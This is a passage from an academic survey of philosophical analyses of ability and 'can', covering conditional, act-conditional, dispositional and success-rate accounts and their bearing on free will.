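Kaufmann finds mixed evidence from negation. If Mary is a shaky singer, "Mary can't sing 'First Love' recognisably" seems to imply that she won't, not just that she has no reliable way of doing it. But suppose floodwater is rising and a group of miners is in one of two shafts. The rescuers don't know which one, and they have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. "We can't block the shaft they are in" sounds true, even though the rescuers might block the right one by luck. The guarantee view accounts for this, but the possibility view doesn't. Kaufmann has no explanation for why Mary's case is different.

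The objection from "cannot but" also concerns negation. "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she will eat one whatever she does. Mandelkern and colleagues call "cannot but", and "have to" in "I have to sneeze", compulsion modals. "Cannot but A" is equivalent to "not able to not-A", so it is the dual of "can", just as □ is the dual of ◇. Any analysis of "can" therefore implies an analysis of compulsion:

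| "S can do A" | "S cannot but do A" |
|---|---|
| A at some relevant world | A at every relevant world |
| A at every relevant world | A at some relevant world |
| A at every world in some cluster | A at some world in every cluster |

The objection is decisive against the view in the middle row, which treats "can" as □ with a single layer. On that view, Ginger cannot but eat another cookie if she eats one at even one relevant world. "Ginger can eat another cookie" means that she eats one at every relevant world. Whatever is true at every relevant world is true at some relevant world, so the sentence would imply that she is compelled to eat another cookie.

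Brown's two-layer view, in the bottom row, avoids that implication. If one action guarantees that Ginger eats a cookie and another guarantees that she doesn't, she can eat one and isn't compelled to. But the dual is still too weak, because it requires only that she might eat one whatever she does. With the two face-down cards, each cluster contains a world where Kenny gets red and a world where he gets black, so he cannot but pick a red card and also cannot but pick a black one, which is absurd. Brown accepts that the dual of "can" is "might", which Mandelkern and colleagues find implausible.

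Kenny has to take one of the two cards, so picking a black card is the same as not picking a red one. If it is plainly false that he can pick a black card, then he cannot avoid picking a red one. This is a reason to think that "Kenny can pick a black card" has the same in-between status as Susie's claim about the bullseye, rather than being plainly false.

The two-layer view gives the right dual if all the worlds in each cluster agree about A. "Some world in every cluster" then amounts to "every world in every cluster", so Ginger is compelled to eat a cookie only if she eats one whatever she does. We could get this result by treating ability sentences as neither true nor false when the worlds in a cluster disagree, much as "the children are asleep" seems neither true nor false when half of them are awake. Mandelkern and colleagues think such a constraint is worth exploring, but they instead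 replace each cluster with a single world, the nearest one where the agent tries the action.

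## Ability as success if one tries

The idea that being able to do something means doing it in the nearest possible world where one tries is a modern version of a much older idea, which Hume stated in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", so that we may stay still or move, whichever we choose. Hume thought that everyone has this "hypothetical liberty" except prisoners in chains. He wanted to show that the dispute over free will was only about words, since people can have this kind of liberty even if their choices follow regularly from their characters and motives.

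In his *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore used this idea to analyze "could have". One morning Moore neither walked a mile in twenty minutes nor ran two miles in five. He could have done the first but not the second, so there must be some sense in which people can do things they don't do. He suggested that "I could have walked" may simply mean "I should have walked if I had chosen", where "should" is an old first-person form of "would". On this reading, Moore couldn't have run two miles in five minutes, because he wouldn't have done so even if he had chosen to. He could have walked the mile even if every event has a cause that makes it inevitable, because a different choice would have been a different cause.

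### From choosing to trying

Moore also wrote "I could have if I had chosen", as though it meant the same thing. Austin argues at length in *Ifs and Cans* that it doesn't. An ordinary conditional such as "If I run, I pant" implies that if I am not panting, I am not running, but it doesn't imply that I am panting. "I can if I choose" does imply that I can, but not that if I can't, I don't choose to. Austin compares it to "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether you want them or not. Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, adds that this wording leads to a regress, because the analysis of "could have" itself contains "could have".

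Putting "would" in the main clause removes these problems, but choosing is still not enough. Kittle's example is Max, who usually runs 5 km and agrees to join a friend for 15. He has to push himself all the way and talk himself out of giving up, so he might easily have chosen to run the distance and then stopped short. Similarly, if Napoleon could have won at Waterloo, he would have done it by planning, riding about and rallying his troops, and choosing to win would have been only the start. Later versions of the analysis therefore often replace choosing with trying, which can go on for as long as the task does. This gives the conditional analysis in its usual form:

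S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

On Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, that amounts to:

"S can do A" is true at a possible world w if and only if S does A at the world nearest to w where S tries to do A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the conditional analysis is a special case of the possibility view, with only one relevant world. But which world is relevant depends on the act, and this solves several of the earlier problems. Maisy, who doesn't know the combination of the safe, would dial 448-961-5237 if she tried to, but if she tried to open the safe, she would almost certainly dial something else. The analysis separates the two acts because it uses a different world for each. It also blocks the argument about Kenny's cards. He would pick a red-or-black card if he tried to, but at the nearest world where he tries to pick a red one, he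 may get a black one.

The analysis also handles Susie's case well. There may be no fact about whether she would hit the bullseye if she tried. If so, the analysis implies that there is no fact about whether she can hit it, which matches the in-between status that Mandelkern and colleagues give her claim. It also implies that she can utter the first sentence of the *Tractatus*, since she would if she tried. More generally, the things people would do if they tried are roughly the things we say they can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that anyone who rejects the analysis still has to explain why it comes so close to being right.

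One argument for a conditional analysis is a mistake, though. Patrick Nowell-Smith thought it "logically odd" to say that Smith has the ability, the opportunity and an overriding motive to run a mile, but doesn't run it. He concluded that "Smith can run a mile" means that Smith will run it if he has the opportunity and the motive. Austin sets the argument out formally. Let p be the ability, q the opportunity, r the motive and s the action:

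1. The premise is that p, q, r and not-s are never true together.
2. It follows that if p is true, then s is true if q and r are.
3. The analysis also needs the converse, that p is true whenever q and r would lead to s. This doesn't follow.

p, q and r also play the same role in the premise, so the same reasoning would show that having a motive to run a mile just means that one will run it if one has the ability and the opportunity, which is absurd. We have to test the analysis against cases instead, and because it is a biconditional, either of its two conditionals can be false.

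### People who would succeed but are unable

The conditional "they would do A if they tried" isn't sufficient for ability if it can be true of someone who can't do A. Keith Lehrer gave the best-known example in 1968 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and is unable to touch one. But it may be true that he would have taken one if he had chosen to, because in the nearest possible world where he makes that choice, he doesn't have the aversion.

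The best reply, which Mandelkern and colleagues associate with Rogers Albritton, is to deny that the conditional is true. If the man tried to take a red sweet, he might stretch out his hand and then recoil because of his phobia, in which case the analysis correctly implies that he can't take one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a different reply to Albritton, which is to set psychological ability aside and apply the analysis only to the rest. This is less convincing, because a phobia can make someone unable to do something just as a locked door can, and a theory of ability should cover both. The first reply works if the phobia is mild enough that the man can at least reach for the bowl. If nothing could induce him even to start, the nearest world where he tries is presumably one where the phobia is weaker or absent and he succeeds, which would make the conditional true.

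That reply isn't available when the obstacle is a coma. In a case that Mandelkern and colleagues present as a variant of one of Roderick Chisholm's, Len is comatose and can't take a walk. If he tried, he would have to be conscious, so he would succeed. Unlike the phobia, the coma can't stay in place while we imagine him trying. The analysis therefore implies that Len is in a position to walk now. He isn't, although he may well keep the general ability to walk, as someone asleep does.

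Adding a second condition, that S must also be able to try, requires an account of being able to try, and the analysis gives only that S would try if S tried to try. Moore had faced the same difficulty about choosing. When critics objected that a man must also have been able to choose differently, he replied that the man would have chosen differently if he had chosen to make that choice. Moore found no conclusive argument either way about whether this was enough.

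Donald Davidson tried in 1973 to avoid the regress by changing the if-clause. He argued that its main verb must not be one for which it makes sense to ask "Can someone do it?" Trying and choosing both fail this test, so he replaced them with beliefs and desires. On his version, someone can do A intentionally if they do A whenever they have beliefs and desires that rationalise it, that is, give them a reason to do it. For taking a red sweet, these might be a desire for a red sweet and a belief that this is a way of getting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Lehrer's man as a counterexample. He would take the sweet if he had that desire and belief, but his phobia prevents him from having the desire. Davidson's conditional is therefore true of him, yet he can't take the sweet. Changing the verb doesn't solve the problem, because a person may be unable to get into whatever mental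 state the if-clause describes.

In the last example of this kind, John has nothing wrong with him. Ann invites him to dinner, and he replies, "I'm sorry, I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie." He seems to be telling the truth, but if he tried to have dinner with Ann, he would succeed.

Mandelkern and colleagues argue that John is talking about his abilities rather than an obligation or a preference. He may be going to the film alone, just because he wants to see it, in which case he has no obligation. Ann could also object, "Of course you're able to meet me − just skip the movie". That sounds like a good answer, but it would miss the point if John had been talking about what he ought to do or wants to do.

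They regard cases like this as decisive against the conditional analysis, but the cases seem weaker than that. Ann's objection appears to be right, and it also supports the analysis, because a defender can say that John's excuse was a polite falsehood that people usually let pass. The case does show that we often call someone unable to do a thing because they have already decided against it, and the conditional analysis doesn't explain why we talk this way. Len is the more serious counterexample, because saying that he can't take a walk wouldn't be mere politeness.

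### People who are able but would fail

The conditional isn't necessary for ability if someone can do A but wouldn't do it if they tried. Austin's missed putt is the standard example. He tried to hole the ball, and no world is more like the actual world than itself, so the nearest world where he tries is the actual one, where he misses. The analysis therefore implies that he couldn't have holed the putt, yet he kicks himself because he could have. Mandelkern and colleagues make the same point using what we can say before the shot. We can sensibly say that a golfer called Jones is able to make a shot but may still miss it. According to the analysis, the first half means that Jones will make the shot if he tries, and nobody can sensibly assert this and then add that he might not make it if he tries.

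In 1962, Don Locke suggested the reply that the conditional analysis is only about specific ability. When Austin missed, he lacked the specific ability to hole the putt, just as the analysis implies, but he kept the general ability to hole short putts. This would explain why it sounds odd to call him unable to putt. The reply doesn't quite answer Austin, who insists that he is talking about the conditions exactly as they were. It also makes the coma case a worse problem for the analysis, because someone who restricts the analysis to specific ability can no longer defend it by pointing out that Len has the general ability to walk.

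Austin himself considers another reply, that if he tried his hardest and missed, something must have caused him to miss and made him unable to succeed. He attributes this reply to a modern faith that everything has an explanation, which he thinks isn't part of what "can" means. He adds that further experiments might confirm that he could have holed the ball that time, although he didn't. These would presumably be more putts from the same spot, in which case the evidence for his ability is how often he succeeds, and a single failure is only weak evidence against it.

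Kittle lists some cases, collected by Chisholm, in which people try to do something they can do and fail. One man starts on a puzzle he can solve, but abandons it when someone calls him to dinner. Another fails because he tries only half-heartedly. The analysis could reasonably require S to try hard enough, but also requiring that nothing prevent S from doing A would make it circular. As Austin remarks in a footnote about Nowell-Smith, "to be prevented is to be rendered unable", so the analysis would become that people can do whatever they would do if they tried hard enough and weren't unable to do it.

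Sometimes trying to do something causes a person to fail at it. David is healthy and can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally. Not everyone accepts this example. A good reply uses Brian O'Shaughnessy's definition of trying, quoted by Kittle, which is roughly doing whatever one thinks is necessary, with the purpose of performing the action. If David knows that reading takes his mind off his breathing, he can try to breathe normally by picking up a book, and he will succeed. But this reply works only if he knows that reading helps, and a healthy person who has never thought about it can also breathe normally.

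A false belief can also make trying fail. In another case from Mandelkern and colleagues, a lift is wired wrongly, so that the ground-floor button takes John to the basement and the basement button to the ground floor. John doesn't know this, and he will press one of the two. If he tried to avoid the ground floor, he would press the basement button and arrive at the ground floor. So, on the conditional analysis, he can't avoid the ground floor. By the same reasoning, he can't avoid the basement. The analysis therefore implies that he is compelled to go to both, although he will end up at only one.

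We could reply that, in one sense, John can't avoid the ground floor because he doesn't know how to, just as Maisy can't open the safe. That makes each verdict more tolerable on its own, but we still can't accept both. The analysis considers only what would happen if he tried to avoid a particular floor, but to find out whether he is compelled to go there, we need to consider everything he might try.

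### Choosing the nearest world to fit

We could correct all these verdicts by changing the rule for picking the nearest world. For the putt, we could pick a world where Austin holes the ball, and for David, one where trying doesn't disturb his breathing. For John's dinner, we could pick one where he tries to go and doesn't get there. The formalism allows this, since the rule is just a function that takes a supposition and a world and returns another world.

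With this new rule, the analysis would no longer be about what people would do if they tried. In the case of the putt, we would have to treat some other world as more like the actual world than the actual world is. We also couldn't use such a rule to find out what someone can do. Suppose a strong swimmer tends to panic in deep water, and we want to know whether she can swim across a lake. With the ordinary rule, we imagine her setting out, still prone to panic, and ask how far she would get. If the rule is to pick whichever world gives the right verdict, we must know whether she can swim across before we can pick a world. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that a theory of this kind neither predicts nor explains anything unless someone can describe the new rule independently. Their act conditional analysis keeps the ordinary rule and changes what the person tries to do, while dispositional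 theories give up the simple conditional.

### The free will dispute

Hume and Moore hoped that the analysis would also reconcile free will with determinism. In one respect it would, because even if the past and the laws of nature settle everything people do, it may still be true that they would have acted differently if they had tried to. Peter van Inwagen replied in 1983, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this achieves very little. Even if compatibilists, who think that people can be able to do otherwise if determinism is true, found a conditional analysis with no counterexamples of the kind above, they would still need a reason to believe it, because it is the central premise of their case. Van Inwagen argues that nobody could do otherwise if determinism were true. If his arguments are sound, any analysis that implies the opposite is false, so compatibilists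 can't answer him just by stating the analysis. It could still help people who already find his arguments unconvincing, by showing them how someone in a deterministic world might be able to do otherwise.

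## Ability as having an available action that would succeed

The conditional analysis gets the miswired lift wrong because it considers only what would happen if John tried to avoid one particular floor. Mandelkern and colleagues propose that we consider everything he could sensibly try. Their act conditional analysis is:

"S can do A" is true at a possible world w if and only if S has some practically available action B such that S does A at the world nearest to w where S tries to do B.

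B may be A itself or something else. Chisholm had sketched a similar analysis in 1964, along with a serious objection to it. Mandelkern and colleagues try to avoid the objection by counting only practically available actions, roughly those that S could reasonably decide on in the circumstances.

The analysis of compulsion follows from the analysis of "can":

1. "S cannot but do A" means that S isn't able to avoid doing A.
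2. So there is no available action B such that S avoids doing A at the nearest world where S tries to do B.
3. For each B there is just one nearest world, and S either does A there or doesn't.
4. So, for every available action B, S does A at the nearest world where S tries to do B.

In other words, S will do A whatever she tries. Step 3 relies on Stalnaker's assumption that there is a single nearest world. If several worlds could tie for nearest, as in David Lewis's theory of conditionals, S would count as compelled to do A if she *might* do A whatever she tried. The same result made Brown's view implausible.

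Suppose that two actions are available to John in the lift:

| What John tries to do | Button he presses | Where he arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the ground floor | Ground floor | Basement |
| Go to the basement | Basement | Ground floor |

He can get to the ground floor because he arrives there in one row, and he isn't compelled to go there because he doesn't arrive there in both rows. The same is true of the basement. If at least one action is available, nobody can be compelled to do two incompatible things, since they would have to do both in the same row.

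*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023) describes Mirabel, an excellent darts player who sees left and right reversed and doesn't know it. If she tried to hit the left half of the board, she would hit the right half, so the conditional analysis implies that she is unable to hit the left. But she would hit the left half if she tried to hit the right, and that action is available to her.

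### The earlier counterexamples

John tells Ann that he isn't able to come to dinner because he is going to a film. On the new analysis, this may be literally true, even though he would get to dinner if he tried. Because he has already decided on the film, going to dinner isn't among his available actions, and none of the available actions would get him there. Ann replies that he is able to come and should skip the film. Her suggestion brings dinner back into consideration, so her claim is true as well.

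Suppose Lehrer's man with the phobia would take a red sweet if he tried. He still can't take one, because taking one isn't something he could reasonably decide on and so isn't available to him. For a similar reason, Len, who is in a coma, can't take a walk. Mandelkern (2024), in his seminar notes *Week 3*, suggests that by default the available actions include only those that a person can try to do, and Len can't try to do anything. But if no action is available to Len, then "for every available action" is trivially satisfied, so he is compelled both to walk and not to walk. Mandelkern and colleagues assume that there is nearly always at least one available action, so they would have to treat a coma as an exception.

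David breathes abnormally when he tries to breathe normally, but he would breathe normally if he tried to play the piano. If playing the piano is available to him, he can breathe normally, even if that isn't his reason for playing.

In Mandelkern and colleagues' version of the missed shot, which is a harder case, Jones aims to the left of a tree, and a freak gust of wind blows the ball off course. He would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right, so he was able to make it even though he tried and missed. But not every miss involves a better option that the player overlooked. The basketball player Stephen Curry, for example, might know everything relevant about his situation and still miss. If he was too tired to get away from his defender, Mandelkern and colleagues judge that he wasn't able to make that shot. If his attention lapsed, they say that he was able to, because a very specific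 action (aiming with a certain arc and spin) would have worked, and he didn't really try it.

Austin's putt may not fit either description, since he thought an ability can fail for no reason. If no other stroke available to him would have gone in, the act conditional analysis implies, as the simpler one does, that he couldn't have holed the putt, and Austin would still reject that conclusion.

In all these cases, the theory's verdict depends on which actions count as available. Mandelkern admits that this gives the theory "an extra degree of freedom". Mandelkern and colleagues had objected to choosing the nearest world to fit our judgements about ability, and the same objection would apply to choosing the available actions that way. They therefore need to explain what makes an action available without relying on those judgements.

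### Lizzie's hundred buttons

In an example from Timothy Williamson, Lizzie faces a hundred numbered buttons, one of which wins a prize. She doesn't know which one it is, and she may press only once. She can press any of the buttons, including the winning one, but it isn't clearly true that she can win the prize.

To make the second judgement more vivid, Mandelkern and colleagues put Lizzie in a falling plane. One of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot, and the rest ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie says, "I can!" When they learn that she has no idea which button to press, they will rightly blame her. Their blame is good evidence that she shouldn't have said it, but weaker evidence that it wasn't true, because we also blame people for saying things they have no reason to believe.

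The act conditional analysis seems to make it too easy for Lizzie to win. If button 7 is the winning button and pressing it is an available action, then she has an available action that would win her the prize. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that availability depends on the goal under discussion. To decide whether S can do A, we consider the actions that S could reasonably choose in order to do A or not to do A. S must know that the action is a way of doing one or the other. Such knowledge isn't enough by itself, because the action must also be reasonable in other respects, and the account is only a guide to what typically counts as available.

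| Sentence | Available actions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Lizzie can press button 7" | Pressing button 7; not pressing it | True, since she would press it if she tried |
| "Lizzie can win", given what she knows | Winning; pressing nothing | Neither clearly true nor clearly false |
| "Lizzie can win", given all the facts | The same, and pressing button 7 | True, since she would win if she pressed it |

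In the second row, pressing button 7 isn't available because Lizzie doesn't know whether it is a way of winning. Winning is available, since she knows that winning is a way of winning. But if she tried to win, she would press some button, and there is no fact about which one, so there is no fact about whether she would win.

Maisy's safe is the same kind of case. Dialling 448-961-5237 is available when we ask whether she can dial that number, but not when we ask whether she can open the safe. This is why no single choice of relevant worlds gave both right answers. Mandelkern points out that we can rewrite the act conditional analysis as a possibility view, on which the relevant worlds are the nearest ones where S tries each of the available actions. The new feature is that these worlds change with the act we are asking about.

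The rescuers in Kaufmann's flooded mine example are in the same position as Lizzie. They can block either shaft but don't know which one the miners are in. Kaufmann judges "We can block the shaft they are in" to be false, but the act conditional analysis, applied as in Lizzie's case, makes it neither clearly true nor clearly false. If Kaufmann is right, the analysis should make such claims false when people would have to guess.

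The act conditional analysis also has a puzzling logical consequence. If button 7 is the winning one, pressing it guarantees that Lizzie wins. So as long as the available actions stay the same, "Lizzie can press button 7" implies "Lizzie can win". This means that whenever "Lizzie can win" isn't true, "Lizzie can press button 7" isn't true either, although it sounds true in almost any conversation. Mandelkern and colleagues answer that we can never observe it being untrue, because as soon as someone mentions pressing button 7, that becomes the goal, the available actions change, and the sentence becomes true.

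They have some independent evidence for the implication, without which this would look like an excuse. Suppose Matt says that Lizzie is unable to win. Sally replies that Lizzie can press the first button, and the second, and so on, that one of these is the winning button, and that Lizzie can therefore press the winning button and win. Matt could reasonably take back what he said. Anyone who denies the implication has to explain why Sally's argument is so persuasive.

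### What the agent knows and what is the case

The last two rows of the table correspond to two readings of the same sentence. On the subjective reading, we describe Lizzie's situation using only what she knows about it, so we might say that she can't turn on the autopilot because she doesn't know which button to press. On the objective reading, we use all the relevant facts, so a bystander who knows the wiring can truly say, "Lizzie can win the prize; she just has to push the seventh button." Mandelkern and colleagues consider the subjective reading the usual one.

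Jones counts as able to make his golf shot only on the objective reading, because he didn't know that there would be a gust of wind. He did know that aiming to the right would work if there was one. David, too, counts as able only on the objective reading if he has never noticed that the piano takes his mind off his breathing.

Mandelkern and colleagues use another game of darts to distinguish the objective reading of "can" from the circumstantial reading, on which Lizzie can win because it can happen that she wins. Even when we ignore what people know, the agentive reading still depends on their skill. Susie is now playing against Smith, an expert. The darts are slightly heavier than usual, and neither player knows this. It sounds true that Smith is able to hit the bullseye and need only allow for the extra weight. The same claim about Susie doesn't sound true, although it can happen that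 either of them hits the bullseye. Some adjusted throw would have worked for Smith if he had tried it, but no throw would definitely have worked for Susie.

If this account is right, S is able to do A only if there is some action that she knows to be a way of doing A, at least given the facts of her situation. This knowledge is not enough for ability, since Pat may know many ways to do a ski stunt and still might fail whichever one he tried.

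### From one occasion to many

So far the analysis covers only specific ability. For general ability, Mandelkern and colleagues add an operator, GEN, which means roughly "generally":

"S can do A" is true as a general claim if and only if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, S has an available action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B.

Which situations are normal depends on the act. For "George can make great ratatouille", they are situations where George has the ingredients and a kitchen. The suitable proportion also varies. "Rats carry bubonic plague" may be true although few rats carry it, and "Curry can make this kind of shot" may be true if he makes a very difficult shot half the time. It is less clear what is normal for Kittle's Marvin, who can memorise a pack of cards only while one particular song is playing. There are no usual conditions for doing this, and if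 we call the song normal just because Marvin needs it, then any condition a person needs would count as normal.

The operator GEN also accounts for an ambiguity that Lewis noticed. "John can speak Greek" may mean that he is fluent, or only that he could learn it, which an ape could not. If GEN comes first, the sentence means that in enough normal situations there is something John can try that will result in his speaking Greek, so he is fluent. If GEN comes second, it means that there is something he can try now, such as taking lessons, that will result in his speaking Greek in enough normal situations.

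Mandelkern and colleagues also apply GEN to things that can't try. On their account, "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" means that enough normal people have an available action, such as loading the elevator and pressing "up", that would result in its carrying the weight. Mandelkern supports this with a judgement about chances. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the cable will snap under such a load. Then the chance that the elevator can carry the load seems to be 70%, which is the chance of success if somebody tries it.

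The proposal doesn't work for "This black hole is able to absorb that galaxy", because nobody is trying to do anything. Mandelkern concludes that "able" has a circumstantial reading here. To apply the proposal to a language model, we would have to decide whether the available actions belong to the model or to the person who writes its prompts.

### Whether the agent can try

The phobia is again a problem for the analysis if the person doesn't know about it. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, describe Mari, who has the same phobia of red sweets but whose therapist has convinced her that she doesn't. Someone offers her a bowl of them. As far as she knows, she could take one, and it would be reasonable for her to decide to. So taking a sweet is available on the subjective reading. At the nearest world where she tries, she doesn't have the phobia and she takes one.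 The analysis therefore implies that she can take a sweet, even though her phobia prevents her from trying to.

As Kearl and Wallace acknowledge, Mandelkern and colleagues say only that an action is *typically* available if the agent could reasonably decide on it. They could treat Mari as an exception, or insist on the objective reading, on which her phobia is one of the relevant facts. The simplest rule would be the one in Mandelkern's notes, that an action isn't available if the person can't try to do it. This gives the right answer, but it uses "can" to explain what "can" means.

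On O'Shaughnessy's definition, trying to take a sweet is already acting, with the purpose of taking one, so asking what Mari can try to do is asking what she can do. Replacing "can do" with "can try to do" might still be progress if trying were instead a simple mental event that came before the action. Critics argue that the analysis therefore faces a dilemma. If its account of availability doesn't settle what a person is able to try, cases like Mari's will refute the analysis. If it does settle this, it is already an account of being able to act, and the conditional is unnecessary.

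The second half of the dilemma seems too strong. Even if we had an account of what Lizzie can try, we would still need the conditional to work out whether she can win. But the dilemma shows that the analysis explains some abilities in terms of others.

Mandelkern and colleagues accept this. They say their aim is "elucidation, not reductive analysis", and that facts about a person's abilities may help to determine what she could reasonably decide on. Their own account of "S can try to do A" requires only that S have an available action such that, if she tried to do it, she would be trying to do A. Anyone to whom A is available can therefore try to do A. They defend this with sentences that make good sense, such as "John can't fix the fridge; he can only try to".

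Kearl and Wallace doubt that trying can both be so easy and explain what ability is. They discuss cases from Barbara Vetter, who argues that people can do some things without trying to do anything. A good running back in American football sees a gap in the line and immediately runs through it, and an improviser responds to a partner without deciding to. We can answer that they try without being aware of it. But then trying may be little more than whatever happens in a person when she acts, and it can't explain much about how she is able to act.

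### Basic actions, and two kinds of theory

Their deeper objection concerns basic actions, which a person can do without having to do anything else first, such as raising an arm or deciding where to have lunch. Jones can make the shot because he can aim to the right of the tree, and perhaps he can aim there because he can move his arms in a certain way. Eventually we reach something he doesn't do by doing anything else. According to the analysis, he can do this if it is available to him and he would do it if he tried. But the analysis doesn't explain what makes it available, so it assumes the most basic abilities and explains only the ones that depend on them.

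Whether this matters depends on what the analysis is for. A semantic theory of "can" must explain which sentences are true in which situations, and how their truth depends on the meanings of their parts. It may take facts about ability for granted, just as a theory of the word "taller" may take people's heights for granted. The examples of the lift and Lizzie's buttons are evidence about this kind of theory, and the objection about basic actions does little to weaken such a theory.

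A theory of the nature of ability has to say what being able to do something consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditional analysis, if it were true, would give the conditions for having an ability "without making reference to the idea of ability itself". The act conditional analysis doesn't do this if availability depends on what the agent can try to do. This problem is most serious in the dispute about free will. An incompatibilist, who thinks that nobody could do otherwise if determinism were true, may also doubt that anyone could *try* to do otherwise, so assuming that people could would beg the question against her.

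Kearl and Wallace make the same complaint about an analysis David Lewis left in notes at his death, which relies on basic actions without saying what they are. On Lewis's account, S is able to do A if there is some basic action such that doing it would be doing A, and there is no obstacle to doing it. An obstacle is something that would prevent S from acting even if things were slightly different. Mari's phobia is an obstacle, so Lewis's account gives the right answer about her.

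Every attempt to reduce ability to conditionals has failed so far, and Kearl and Wallace infer, without claiming proof, that the next one probably will too. Their better reason is that a person's ability seems to explain why the conditional is true. Because Jones is able to aim to the right, he would do so if he tried, which makes the conditional a sign of his ability and not what the ability consists in.

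## Ability as a disposition or a rate of success

A conditional analysis of fragility is as tempting as one of ability, and it fails in much the same way. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. A crystal glass that would turn into steel the moment before a blow landed is fragile now, yet it wouldn't break. The change to steel is a fink, which removes a disposition just when it is about to show. A glass stuffed with foam packaging is also fragile and wouldn't break either. The packaging is a mask, which stops a disposition from showing without removing it.

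The conditional can also be true of things that aren't fragile. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, describe a sturdy concrete block that would break if struck, but only because the blow would set off a bomb. Their explanation of all these cases is that fragility depends mainly on lasting facts about the thing itself, such as its molecular structure, while what would happen if it were struck also depends on its surroundings, such as packaging or bombs.

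The counterexamples to the conditional analysis of ability look very similar to those for dispositions. When a gust of wind carries a good golfer's putt off line, the wind masks the golfer's ability. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, likens people who can't try to act to a dead wire attached to a device that would switch on the current if anybody touched the wire. The wire isn't disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it would conduct it, because the touch would change the wire. Len is like the wire because he would have to wake from his coma to try. So the problem may be with conditionals rather than with the idea that ability connects trying with succeeding.

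### Dispositions to succeed when trying

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara took this way out in the 2000s, and Randolph Clarke named their position the new dispositionalism. They keep the connection between trying and succeeding but treat it as a disposition. Fara's formula is:

An agent has the ability to do something in given circumstances if and only if it is disposed to do it when it tries to in those circumstances.

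Someone who can do a handstand keeps this disposition on a rocking boat, just as the glass stays fragile in its packaging. The formula doesn't explain what a disposition is. Fara prefers an account without conditionals, while Smith and Vihvelin think conditionals still have a role, though a complicated one.

Vihvelin's 2004 version adapts David Lewis's analysis of dispositions. Roughly, S can do A if S has some intrinsic properties B such that, if S chose to do A and kept B for long enough, the choice and B would together cause S to do A. For the glass, we imagine that it keeps its crystal structure when struck, so the change to steel no longer matters. But a packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break, so masks need further treatment. Vihvelin supplemented Lewis's analysis in a later book.

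All three wanted to show that people can be able to do otherwise even if determinism is true. Sugar stays soluble even if the past and the laws of nature ensure that nobody will ever put it in water, and a person could keep an unused ability in the same way. They also apply the idea to a case from Harry Frankfurt. A woman decides on her own to do one thing, while someone stands ready to alter her brain if she is about to choose another. Most people judge that she couldn't have done the other thing. The new dispositionalists say she could have, because the person standing by hasn't touched her dispositions.

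Clarke accepts that she keeps a capacity but denies that this is enough for ability. Suppose that something would stop me if I tried to do A, and that neither its presence nor its effect is up to me. Then, Clarke writes, "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and in an ordinary sense I am unable to do A.

The new dispositionalists can reply that I lack only the specific ability, and that their theory is about general ability, which survives masks (a content filter that blocks a model's answers might be one). This defends the theory well but gives up much of what they wanted from it. As Jaster points out, hardly anyone doubts that people in a deterministic world would have general abilities they don't use. The dispute is about whether they could have acted otherwise in their actual situation. Ann Whittle argues in *Dispositional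 Abilities* (2010) that once we separate the two kinds of ability, which she calls global and local, an analysis of ability doesn't establish compatibilism.

### Where trying is impossible or does not help

The coma case remains a problem for the view that ability is a disposition. Betty is comatose and can't raise her arm, but she may still have the disposition to raise it when she tries. Fara answers that nothing has a disposition to react to conditions it can't be in. He says a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, because nobody can drop it. Clarke finds this implausible, since by the same reasoning salt would stop being soluble if we sealed it in an unbreakable container.

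Vihvelin answers that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions, which can include dispositions to form intentions in response to desires and beliefs. In some contexts we call Betty able to raise her arm because she has the simple disposition, and in others we call her unable because she lacks the rest of the bundle. Vetter and Jaster reply by imagining Betty in a coma that prevents every mental state but leaves intact all the mechanisms that lead from one mental state to the next. She still has every disposition she needs to add 279 and 315 in her head, yet in an important sense she can't add them. A disposition needs only a mechanism that would turn an input into an output, but an agent with an ability must also be able to supply the input.

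Some people can do things that they don't do by trying. Vetter imagines a brilliant poet who sits at her desk for days without writing a poem, and then one comes to her while she is doing the dishes. Other people move gracefully until they try to. Fara's broad notion of trying may help here. He can try to fall asleep by closing his eyes and doing long division, so perhaps the poet can try to write by going for a walk. But the notion is too broad if it includes anything that makes success more likely. Getting on a trampoline would then count as trying to jump three metres high, and Vetter would wrongly count as able to jump that high because she could get on one.

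People can also be able to do things that they rarely succeed in doing. Usain Bolt was able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he nearly always failed when he tried, so it is odd to say that he was disposed to. The philosophers Ernest Sosa and John Greco have described abilities in terms of success, and we can read them as saying that people are able to do what they would do well if they did it at all. That fits the poet, who writes excellent poems when she writes any, but it makes some abilities too easy to have. It implies that Bolt was able to run 100 metres in under five seconds, because he would have done it well if he had done it at all.

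### Jaster's success view

Jaster also explains ability by success, but she asks how often the agent succeeds:

An agent S is able to do an action A if and only if S does A in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations where S intends to do A.

Jaster defines the modal success rate as P/I, where I is the size of the set of relevant situations in which S intends to do A, and P is the size of the set of those in which S also does it. A track record, such as a model's benchmark score, covers only actual attempts. It is evidence about the modal success rate, but someone who has never struck a match may still be able to light one. As Jaster notes, there may be infinitely many relevant situations, so measuring P and I takes more than counting.

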